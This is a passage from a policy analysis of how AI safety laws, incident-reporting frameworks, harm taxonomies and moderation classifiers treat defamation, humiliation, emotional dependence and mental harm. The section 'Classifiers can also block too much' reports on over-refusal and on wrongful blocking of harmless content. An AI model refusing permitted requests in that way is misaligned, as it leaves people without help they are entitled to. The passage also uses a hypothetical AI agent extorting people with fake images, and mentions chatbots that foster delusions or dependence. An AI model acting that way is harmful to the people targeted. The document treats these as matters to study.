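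"Serious injury" appears right after "death" in a definition about weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, so a judge could easily conclude that legislators meant only physical injury. The text also supports a broader reading, but a company deciding what to test for has an incentive to choose the narrower one.

Whether mental injury counts would matter in only a few cases. Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, makes fake sexual images of 60 people and threatens to publish them unless they pay. Nobody pays, but all 60 develop severe post-traumatic stress. Extortion is on the list of crimes, so the cause condition is met. The size condition is also met if mental injury counts and a court treats the campaign as one incident. If only physical injury counts, the victims' harm falls outside the definition. Humiliation that doesn't make anybody ill falls outside it on either reading.

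Under SB 53, reputational harm could count only as a loss of property. The law includes "intangible property", which might cover some business assets, but a job applicant's good name is much harder to fit into that category. The law also excludes losses in the value of shares. A false report of fraud could cut a company's market value by $3 billion, and none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. This excludes one of the few kinds of reputational damage with a market price, so having a price isn't enough to make a harm count. A likely reason for the exemption is that share prices can fall on a rumour and recover the next day.

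### New York and Illinois use the same thresholds

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as California's SB 53 (50 people and $1 billion), the same conditions about cause and the same exemption for equity. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's whole text with SB 53 or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions.

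Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. Both new laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The states differ mainly in enforcement. The Illinois deadline and fines below come from the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

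| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
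| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Because the three states use the same definition, a company can write one framework for all of them, but any harm California left out is also missing from the New York and Illinois laws. New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits make the rules stricter for harms that already count, but they don't add new ones. OpenAI has since used the definition's 50-death and $1 billion figures in its own governance framework.

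From 2028, the office that administers New York's RAISE Act must publish an annual report that includes any recommended changes to the law, and those recommendations are not limited to which companies it covers. The Illinois bill has a similar provision, starting in 2029.

Only state attorneys general can enforce these laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Someone in Asato's position would have to sue under a different law.

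### The EU's list of examples and list of requirements

The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of harms. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), includes risks with actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. But the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

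Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with these duties. The final text of its safety section, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has two lists of risks, and the lists have very different effects.

Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every company following the Code must treat as systemic: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.1 is much broader. It sets out five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and gives examples that companies must draw on when listing possible risks themselves. The examples include public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, false content and non-consensual intimate images. Dependence on a companion bot, an invented fraud conviction and a fake nude could all plausibly fall under Appendix 1.1.

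However, a company has to consider these examples only as possibilities, and it then decides which are systemic for its own model. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

A company in xAI's position could argue that fake sexual images don't meet the first requirement, because people can also make them with older and weaker tools. Critics could reply that a popular chatbot lets far more people make them, and far more quickly. But the Code treats reach and speed only as "contributing" characteristics, which don't replace the requirement about capabilities. The case for counting dependence on companion bots may be stronger, since a more advanced model may be better at conversation that keeps people up all night.

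If the company decides that a risk is systemic, that risk alone can block a release. The company must define what level of risk is acceptable and may proceed only if the model stays within it. Otherwise it must reduce the risk first, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. None of this requires putting a price on the harm, since the Code allows companies to estimate risks in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as in euros.

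For each of the four mandatory risks, a company must also define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. OpenAI's governance framework has no such tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The mandatory list was longer in the Code's second draft. It had five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, which could happen if many organisations used the same biased model to make important decisions about people. Privacy violations and non-consensual intimate images were already on a secondary list of risks that companies committed only to consider.

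The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, took discrimination off the mandatory list as well. It also weakened the secondary list, retitling it as risks "for potential consideration". Under the draft, companies commit to "selecting" the risks that are significant enough to assess further. Critics said this downgraded fundamental rights. That is clearly true of discrimination, but less so of intimate images, which already ranked lower.

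The independent experts who drafted the Code accepted that these risks were serious, but wrote that the risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". This makes some sense, because an employer who uses a model to screen job applicants knows what the job is and who applied, and the model's developer doesn't.

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, describes gaps in each of those other laws.

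| Law | What it offers | The gap, according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's rules for AI systems | Risk management for high-risk systems, and rights assessments by some of the organisations that use them | Many products built on a model aren't high-risk, and their developers may be unable to fix a problem in the model itself |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data, and impact assessments | Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and so outside the law |
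| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments that include fundamental rights | These apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Duties for the largest "gatekeeper" companies | Some model developers aren't gatekeepers, and the law doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights |

CDT gives good reasons to doubt that the laws together cover the serious cases. For example, an image generator built into a huge social network could fall under the Digital Services Act, while the same model in a small "nudify" app would not. Each law doesn't have to cover every model, but at least one should cover each serious case.

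CDT also disputed the drafters' focus on high-impact capabilities. It pointed out that, under the AI Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against people who used it. This is good evidence that more advanced models can create new discrimination risks, but it doesn't show that they create new risks involving intimate images. CDT's argument about reach is more convincing for those images.

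Later that month, CDT's European office signed an open letter with the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025). The signatories complained that companies would no longer have to investigate these risks and could choose which ones to assess. Outside evaluators wouldn't correct the omissions, because they would look only at the risks the company had selected.

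The letter also responds to the argument that the Code should be easy to comply with because it resembles safety frameworks many companies already use. The signatories looked at those frameworks and found that all but one made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. If regulators model the law on those frameworks, they are likely to copy the gaps instead of filling them.

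The final Code, published in July 2025, made some of the changes critics wanted. Fundamental rights became one of the five types of risk that every company must start from, and drawing on the examples is no longer optional. The final text also includes public mental health, which was missing from the lists in the second draft. But discrimination was not restored to the mandatory list, and a risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A company must therefore consider non-consensual images, but it can still conclude that they aren't a systemic risk.

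### When one person's distress must be reported

The EU's rules for reporting incidents have a much lower threshold than its rules for assessing risks. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code specifies that harm to health can be "mental and/or physical". One victim is enough, and a company must report even if its model caused the harm only indirectly or the company only has good reason to suspect a link.

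Suppose a woman in Dublin develops psychosis after months of talking to a chatbot, and the company learns that its model probably contributed. If her illness counts as serious, the EU Code gives the company 15 days to report it. California law wouldn't require the company to report her case, or even 51 like it, because a chatbot that reinforces delusions doesn't meet the law's condition on how the harm is caused. A fake nude of her could also be reportable in the EU if it involved a legal breach, such as a breach of data protection law.

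The deadlines give a rough idea of which incidents the drafters considered most urgent. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They have 15 days to report mental harm, the same as for physical harm, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment.

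Reporting an incident doesn't take a model off the market, but companies must use information about serious incidents when they list a model's possible risks. They must also review their safety framework if an incident suggests that a model's risks aren't acceptable.

It is hard to tell when the duty applies. Gomez and colleagues point out that the fundamental rights criterion would require a company to identify every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach each one and then find signs of a breach in its own data. "Serious" harm to health has no agreed measure. California's threshold of 50 people is much easier to apply, but it misses moderate harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but injures fewer than 50 of them and does less than $1 billion in damage.

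### Testing incident rules on ten cases

Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, also tested how well such rules catch real incidents. They designed a framework based on existing AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, then applied it to ten incidents. They didn't test SB 53 or the AI Act directly.

The framework has eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

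1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall within the framework's scope?
3. Is it so dangerous that it needs immediate escalation, such as help with a CBRN weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least Level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
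7. Has it done irreversible damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider problem?

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, which means that they needed an international response. Two led to an alert and three to no further action. The escalated incidents included a state-sponsored cyberattack, the Grok images and a case about psychological harm from chatbots. The last was based on OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

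Both the Grok images and the psychological harm passed the severity test only because they were grouped. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single Grok image might score only Level 2 or 3, so millions of such images assessed one at a time would never pass. Under the fourth criterion, assessors could treat them as one incident with a common cause. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related IT failures that have the same root cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining several.

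The severity test requires Level 4, but Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached that level in any category of harm when they applied the scale's written descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories. The descriptions didn't fit distress, emotional dependence or violations of dignity, and the framework had no way to add up scores from different categories. Yet elsewhere, the paper rates the Grok images at Level 4 to 5 in aggregate.

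The assessors probably used their judgement. Grouping let them consider millions of images together, and they concluded that the total harm was severe even though the written scale didn't support that rating. This conclusion seems right, and Gomez and colleagues note that regulators also treated both cases as severe. But a company that followed the scale literally could have stopped at Level 3 and escalated neither case. Grouping solves the problem of many small harms, but it doesn't describe what severe humiliation would look like.

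Psychological harm from chatbots is also hard to handle because it has no clear beginning or end. If 500,000 people across many countries are at risk every week, the criteria for international spread are always met. Escalating every week would make escalation meaningless, but the problem would stay hidden without any escalation. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in the rate of harm instead.

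The test is only weak evidence of how the framework would work in practice, because it covers just ten incidents and the same people designed the framework, chose the cases and decided which outcomes were correct. They acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgements, and disagreement is likely over whether an incident is Level 3 or Level 4. Their criticisms of SB 53 and the AI Act are stronger, because anyone can check them against the legal texts. To test the framework properly, they propose exercises with a wider range of participants. The Grok case would be worth including, to see whether people who hadn't designed the framework would also group the images and call the result severe.

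## How do harm taxonomies and classifiers treat insult, defamation and distress?

Companies only occasionally decide whether to release a model, but once people are using it, they constantly have to decide whether to allow particular prompts and outputs. For this they rely on usage policies, harm taxonomies and harm classifiers. Harm taxonomies list the kinds of content a company wants to catch. Harm classifiers are models that label prompts or outputs by type of harm, so that software or staff can block, flag or review them.

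Harm taxonomies and classifiers cover far more insults, false accusations and distress than frontier safety frameworks do. OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, for example, ban using its products for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and for non-consensual intimate content. A single message can break these rules even if it does far less damage than a risk must threaten to fall under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

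### Anthropic's harm framework

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) explains how the company assesses harms beyond the catastrophic ones in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff look at five dimensions:

- physical: bodily health and well-being
- psychological: mental health and cognitive functioning
- economic: money and property
- societal: communities, institutions and shared systems
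- individual autonomy: personal decisions and freedoms

Seven factors are considered within each dimension: likelihood, scale, the people affected, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes, and how feasible it is to mitigate the harm.

The framework lists psychological harm alongside physical and economic harm, with no minimum number of victims. Duration is also a factor, so a year of dependence on a companion bot could count for more than a bad evening.

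The five dimensions do not include reputation. An assessor could record a false claim that a woman was convicted of fraud as an economic harm if she lost her job over it, or as a psychological harm if it made her ill. If she lost only the respect of her neighbours, the assessor would have to interpret one of the dimensions more broadly to include that harm.

Anthropic has published no weights for the dimensions or factors in its harm framework. Suppose one flaw in a model costs 1,000 people $100 each and another leaves ten people depressed for a year. Staff can use the framework to decide what to ask about each flaw, but not which to fix first. Arbitrary weights might be worse than none, and Anthropic describes the approach as evolving and as only one input into its decisions. But without weights, an outsider can't tell whether a psychological harm has ever outweighed a financial one.

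Anthropic says it uses the framework to choose safeguards, including tests before and after launch, detection of misuse and account bans. When it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, applying the framework led to stricter enforcement thresholds. The risks it names in that example are fraud, phishing and influence campaigns, so the example doesn't show how Anthropic would treat humiliation or dependence.

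### What the lists include

MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, has published one of the most detailed harm taxonomies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons tests chatbots with prompts in 12 hazard categories. Meta trained its classifier, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, on a version of the same taxonomy, according to its model card. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model with its own 13 categories.

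| Harm | AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's moderation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Own category | Own category | No category |
| Harassment and insult | No general category; threats, intimidation and sexual harassment appear under crimes | No general category; the same examples appear under crimes | Own category, whoever the target is |
| Hate based on race, religion, disability and similar traits | Own category | Own category | Own category |
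| Exposure of private information | Own category, limited to threats to security | Own category, with the same limit | No category |
| Suicide and self-harm | Own category | Own category | Three categories |
| Sexual images made without consent | Sharing them appears under sex-related crimes | Not named | Not separated from other sexual content |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No category | No category | No category |

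Defamation was a late addition to harm taxonomies and classifiers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) listed 13 hazards but tested only seven, and left defamation and privacy for later. An earlier version of Llama Guard had 11 categories, none for defamation, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. OpenAI's usage policies ban defamation, but its moderation model still has no category for it, so a developer who relies on the model alone gets no defamation score.

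Privacy is on two of the lists, but AILuminate defines it narrowly. A response violates its privacy rule if it reveals sensitive, non-public information, such as a home address or bank password, that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. Revealing someone's affair or abortion might humiliate them without threatening their security in any of these ways. The rule therefore covers hard-to-price privacy harms mainly when they could lead to physical, digital or financial harm.

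The lists also differ on insults. AILuminate's rule on hate protects only sensitive personal characteristics, so it allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record. OpenAI classes hateful remarks about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment. One of NVIDIA's safety models has separate categories for harassment, threats and profanity.

Fake sexual images are a problem for all three lists. AILuminate includes the sharing of intimate content without consent, but version 1.0 tests only text. OpenAI's model can examine images, but its "sexual" category covers whether content is meant to arouse, not whether the person shown consented. It could flag a fake nude of Jess Asato, but it would give a professional model's own photograph the same label. This makes no practical difference to an app that bans all nudity, but an app that allows consensual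 nudity needs another way to find out who consented.

### Where the weights are

People who build classifiers give harms different weights when they choose the categories, the labelling rules, the mix of test examples and the threshold for blocking. They don't have to write down that, for example, an insult matters half as much as a threat.

The categories matter most, because an unlisted harm has no score of its own. Labelling rules then determine what counts within each category. Ghosh and colleagues had three people label each response in the data used to train AILuminate's evaluator, and used the majority label. They told annotators to judge the response rather than the prompt, and said that annotators tend to mark truly ambiguous content as harmless. Meta also lets developers who use Llama Guard change the rules by rewriting the category descriptions.

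Harm counts can depend heavily on whether the prompt or the whole exchange is judged. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), an AI judge's labels for whole exchanges matched the existing prompt labels in only about 63% of audited cases. Most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that received safe answers. If a user tries to get a model to humiliate someone and the model refuses, a company that counts harmful prompts will record the attempt, but one that counts harmful exchanges may not.

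The mix of test examples determines how much each category contributes to an overall score. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazards, and the overall score is the percentage of all responses that break the rules. One defamatory answer therefore counts as much as one set of instructions for nerve gas. Meta also weights categories equally when it reports Llama Guard 4's average accuracy. Many people would think this gives defamation too much weight. Dependence has no prompts, so it doesn't affect the overall score.

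An overall score can still hide a serious weakness in one category. AILuminate grades a system by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and 3 or more earns "Poor". Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 120 of 12,000 responses, including 10 of the 1,000 about defamation. A second system, given the same prompts, breaks them only 60 times, but every violation is defamatory. Its overall ratio is 60/120, or 0.5, which earns "Very Good", but its ratio for defamation is 60/10, or 6, which earns "Poor".

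AILuminate reports both grades, so a careful buyer would notice any difference between them. But Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for non-technical people deciding whether to release or buy a system. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but those grades alone don't show how the models did on defamation.

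### Setting the blocking threshold

Most classifiers produce a score that somebody has to turn into a decision. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes doing this for that model by blocking content when the probability that the first word of the model's output is "unsafe" is above a chosen threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to block safe content compared with letting unsafe content through.

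Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which means blocking a harmless message, and let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, which means letting a harmful one through. If the company blocks the message, it makes a mistake only if the message was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it lets the message through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is better when

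*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If a company thought a missed insult was only half as bad as a wrongful block, it would set the threshold at 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

The formula uses only the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a wrongful block, so a company can apply it without putting a price on humiliation. The ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a miss is one-ninth as harmful as a wrongful block, even if nobody at the company considered that ratio. The threshold is therefore one of the few figures from which an outsider could infer how much weight a company gives to an insult.

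Outsiders can rarely check how a classifier decides what counts as harmful. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, reports that for OpenAI's model "the category schema is visible, but the decision boundary is not". The audit also notes that WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute AllenAI, gives yes-or-no answers about harm without naming the category. Anyone who relies on those answers alone has to treat an insult flagged as harmful the same way as instructions for making a bomb.

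OpenAI's model gives a separate score for each category, so a developer can choose a low threshold for self-harm and a higher one for harassment. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block. But the formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. If only 30% of the messages that score 0.6 are harmful, a threshold based on the raw score will block too much.

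A classifier's measured detection rate can depend heavily on how testers count its borderline labels. In one comparison, Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels some content "controversial", caught 94.9% of harmful prompts when testers counted that label as harmful, but only 82.3% of the same prompts when they didn't.

Harms without a price do well on one of the three tests here. A high harassment score can block a message by itself, even if nobody has died or lost money, but it blocks only that message. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Meta's model card sets a number of harassing or defamatory answers at which a company should withdraw its chatbot.

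### Defamation depends on facts outside the text

The sentence "Jane Smith was convicted of fraud in 2019" is defamatory if it is false and harmless reporting if it is true. A classifier that is given only the text has to assign it the same score in either case. Suppose one in ten such sentences from a chatbot is false. The best available estimate of *p*, the probability that a sentence is defamatory, is then 0.1 for all of them. A threshold of 0.2 would let every false accusation through, while a threshold of 0.05 would block them all, along with nine true statements for each false one.

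The classifier needs more information to solve this problem, such as access to court records, whatever weights are chosen. Meta acknowledges that detecting defamation may require up-to-date factual knowledge and recommends more complex systems where the risk is serious. AILuminate's definition has the same difficulty because it covers only statements that are "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Applying it requires checking whether a statement is false, and private individuals like the job applicant leave few public records to check.

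Developers can test for defamation before release by asking a model about people whose histories they already know. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes such a test of an open model, in which the developers tried to get it to invent a lawsuit against a real private person, or to give a biography that identified the person but got the facts wrong. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, and its other answers either carried disclaimers or couldn't reasonably be linked to a real person. Results varied a lot between languages and names, so a test on a few well-documented English speakers could make a model seem safer than it is.

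The same report describes a test for harmful health advice, after which the team explicitly decided not to block the release. So a developer can consider an everyday harm when deciding whether to release a system. The report doesn't describe a similar decision about defamation.

### Dependence builds up over many messages

Emotional dependence is hard to detect because each message may look harmless. Suppose a companion bot writes "Do you have to go already?" when its user says goodnight. A friend might write the same thing, and a classifier might reasonably put the chance of harm at 0.02. If the bot writes it every night for a year while the user stops seeing his friends, a person reading the whole history might put the chance at 0.7. A classifier that judges one message at a time will still give each message 0.02, so it will never flag the conversation if the threshold is 0.2.

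Each test in AILuminate version 1.0 consists of a single prompt and a single response. Ghosh and colleagues say that it doesn't address hazards that emerge in longer conversations or the cumulative effects of repeated ones. The self-harm categories on all three lists would cover a bot's encouragement of suicide but not the months of isolation before it.

Some researchers now evaluate whole interactions. *MHSafeEval* (2026) does this for AI counselling, using an AI judge to rate how harmful the counsellor's behaviour was. The judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of samples and with another on 80%. But the experts considered most of the samples harmful, so a judge that always answered "harmful" would also have agreed with them often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 and 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

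Even a perfect detector wouldn't determine the right response. OpenAI has a category for people who say they intend to hurt themselves, and blocking their messages could be the worst possible response. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that ChatGPT tries to calm the situation, offers local crisis resources and encourages people to contact professionals or people they trust. That may be better than simply blocking or allowing the message.

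### How accurate are the classifiers?

The best recent comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). They tested specialised classifiers and general-purpose models on 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, plus 300 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the systems caught, and the last row shows the percentage of harmless prompts that they wrongly flagged.

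| Category | Average of 24 systems | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 73.3 | 76.0 | 42.2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 74.4 | 38.0 | 50.0 |
| Privacy | 76.1 | 46.2 | 69.0 |
| Self-harm | 77.6 | 87.4 | 64.2 |
| Physical harm | 90.1 | 95.0 | 87.0 |
| CBRN weapons | 90.5 | 88.0 | 77.4 |
| Harmless prompts | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

On average, the systems missed about a quarter of the prompts involving hate, privacy or self-harm, but about a tenth of those involving physical harm or weapons. Part of the gap comes from the systems' categories. For example, OpenAI's model has no category for privacy, and it missed more than half of the privacy prompts.

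The pattern doesn't follow price exactly. The hardest category, at 65.7%, covers plagiarism, spam and fake credentials. "Harmful manipulation" includes scams and fraud, which cost people money. Systems did much better when they could see the chatbot's answer as well as the prompt, with average detection rising to 88.8% for privacy and 86.4% for self-harm. So part of the difficulty is guessing what a short prompt will lead to.

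The strongest classifiers miss few prompts involving some of these harms. In its strict mode, Qwen3Guard's larger version caught 93% of privacy prompts and 91% of self-harm prompts, though only 85% of hate speech. A developer who uses a weaker classifier has chosen to accept more misses, perhaps because that classifier is free or already built into the product.

These figures probably overstate how well the classifiers perform, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. Each system's figure for a category is precise only to within about nine percentage points. There is no category for defamation, and the researchers say the systems they tested aren't meant to judge whether claims are true.

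OpenAI's own results are less clear-cut. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score out of 1 that combines the share of harmful messages the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, across all possible thresholds. Harassment scored 0.832 and hate 0.790, higher than the 0.725 for violent wrongdoing. Instructions for self-harm scored only 0.673. The tests date from September 2024. Because the scores also depend on how common each harm is in the test data, small differences between categories mean little.

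### People disagree about what is harmful

Classifiers learn from human labels, and people often disagree about insults. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) measured disagreement on a scale where lower scores mean more agreement. Three human raters disagreed more about harassment (43.4) than about hate speech (23.0). Three AI models disagreed less on both, but they also found harassment harder (37.9, compared with 13.5 for hate speech). One likely reason harassment is harder is that hate speech rules name the protected groups, while harassment depends more on who is speaking to whom.

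*DisaBench* (2026) found even more disagreement about harms to disabled people. Its annotators had an average kappa of 0.31 when they judged whether a model's response was harmful. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18). Yet the same annotators rated erasure prompts among the most harmful. People can agree that a kind of disrespect is serious and still disagree about whether a particular sentence is an example of it.

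Majority voting can give a harm little weight when annotators disagree about it. The *DisaBench* annotators gave their highest ratings to harms that matched their own experience of disability. Suppose three people label 100 pitying remarks, and only the one who uses a wheelchair judges them degrading. She is outvoted every time, so the classifier is trained on data that labels all 100 remarks harmless. She might be mistaken, but the training data doesn't record that she disagreed.

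The contrast with physical harm isn't always so strong. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested safety in South Asian languages, agreement (kappa) between an AI judge and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.66 for hate speech and 0.61 for gender and caste discrimination. The prompts in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) were chosen to be borderline, but kappa between human annotators was still 0.55, and their ratings usually differed by only one level on a four-point scale.

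AI judges also disagree about what is safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement (kappa) between automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and WildGuard was especially sensitive to hate speech and sexual harassment. So a company can change how many insults it finds just by switching classifiers.

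### Classifiers can also block too much

The evidence so far suggests that classifiers miss many harms to dignity and mental health, but they can also give offence too much weight. When a model refuses harmless requests, developers call it over-refusal. Anthropic says it cut unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by encouraging safe, helpful answers to ambiguous prompts. The company measured this itself, but a reduction that large suggests the earlier model had been refusing many people without good reason.

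Human labels can push classifiers in the same direction. The study that measured disagreement about harassment also examined 91 cases in which most human raters disagreed with most AI models about a message's intent. It found that people sometimes flagged content, such as political criticism of public figures or death threats with no identifiable target, because it looked harmful on the surface. OpenAI warns that its model can flag a safe refusal merely for discussing harmful content.

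Even a low rate of wrongful blocks matters because most messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are harmful. At the rates that Waibl and colleagues measured, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 70 of them and wrongly block 198 harmless ones. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block, the 70 catches prevent as much harm as 280 wrongful blocks would cause. That is more than the 198 it makes, so the filter is worth using. It isn't worth using if the two mistakes are equally bad, because the 198 wrongful blocks then outweigh the 70 catches.

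Meta's own tests of English outputs are less favourable. The filter caught 69% of harmful content and flagged 11% of harmless content. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, it would block 69 of those and 1,089 harmless ones. It would be worth using only if missing a harmful message were at least about 16 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may be true of instructions for suicide, but it is hard to believe of ordinary rudeness.

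Wrongly blocking what someone writes can itself be a dignitary harm. OpenAI says that its moderation models may be biased against certain demographic groups. To reduce this bias, it trained an earlier version on sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket, so that the model would learn to tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. *Policy Over Purpose* raises a related concern about people who use reclaimed slurs for themselves. Silencing them to protect them from insult treats them with less respect than other users.

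Companies may also block offensive content to protect their own reputations. They have an incentive to do so, because a screenshot of a chatbot using a racial slur can embarrass a company within hours, but there is little evidence that this is their motive. OpenAI says that its moderation model is meant to help developers protect users and "shield their applications from possible harms", which could equally refer to bad publicity or to abuse.

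A company that set its thresholds to avoid embarrassment would give extra weight to only some of the harms that are hard to price. It would block slurs and swearing aggressively, because anyone can recognise them. It would worry less about a false accusation in a private answer to an employer, at least until the victim found out and sued, as Robby Starbuck did. It would have little reason to look for dependence, since people who talk to a companion bot all night are unlikely to complain about it publicly.

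## How do regulators weigh benefits they cannot price?

A company that sets a blocking threshold decides how much an insult matters and seldom has to explain why. American federal agencies make similar decisions when a rule would protect people's dignity or peace of mind at somebody else's expense, but they have to publish their reasoning. For every major rule, generally one with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year, the agency writes a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits. President Reagan introduced the requirement in 1981, and later presidents have kept it with changes.

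### How an agency analyses a rule

*Circular No. A-4* (2023), a guide from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the steps for these analyses. The agency first explains what problem the rule is meant to address. It then describes the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule, and draws up alternatives, such as a stricter version and a weaker one. For each alternative, it estimates the benefits and costs compared with the baseline. It gives them in money where it can, in other units where it can't, and in words where it has no numbers. The agency sends the rule and the analysis to the OMB review office that Sunstein used to run. OMB has warned agencies that it may return a rule if the analysis has problems.

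Costs are usually easier to price than benefits, including in impact studies of AI rules. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, give the example of a rule that makes schools serve apples instead of potato chips. Most of the cost is the difference in price between an apple and a bag of chips. To price the benefit, the agency has to know whether children will eat the apples, whether their health will improve, and what any gain in self-esteem, which has no market price, is worth to them. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, argues that this imbalance has favoured industry, which can document its costs at market prices, although he grants that cost-benefit analysis has sometimes supported beneficial rules.

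### Dignity in the executive orders and Circular A-4

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, tells agencies to include costs and benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". An agency should adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify" the costs. A rule can therefore go ahead even if its priced benefits are smaller than its priced costs.

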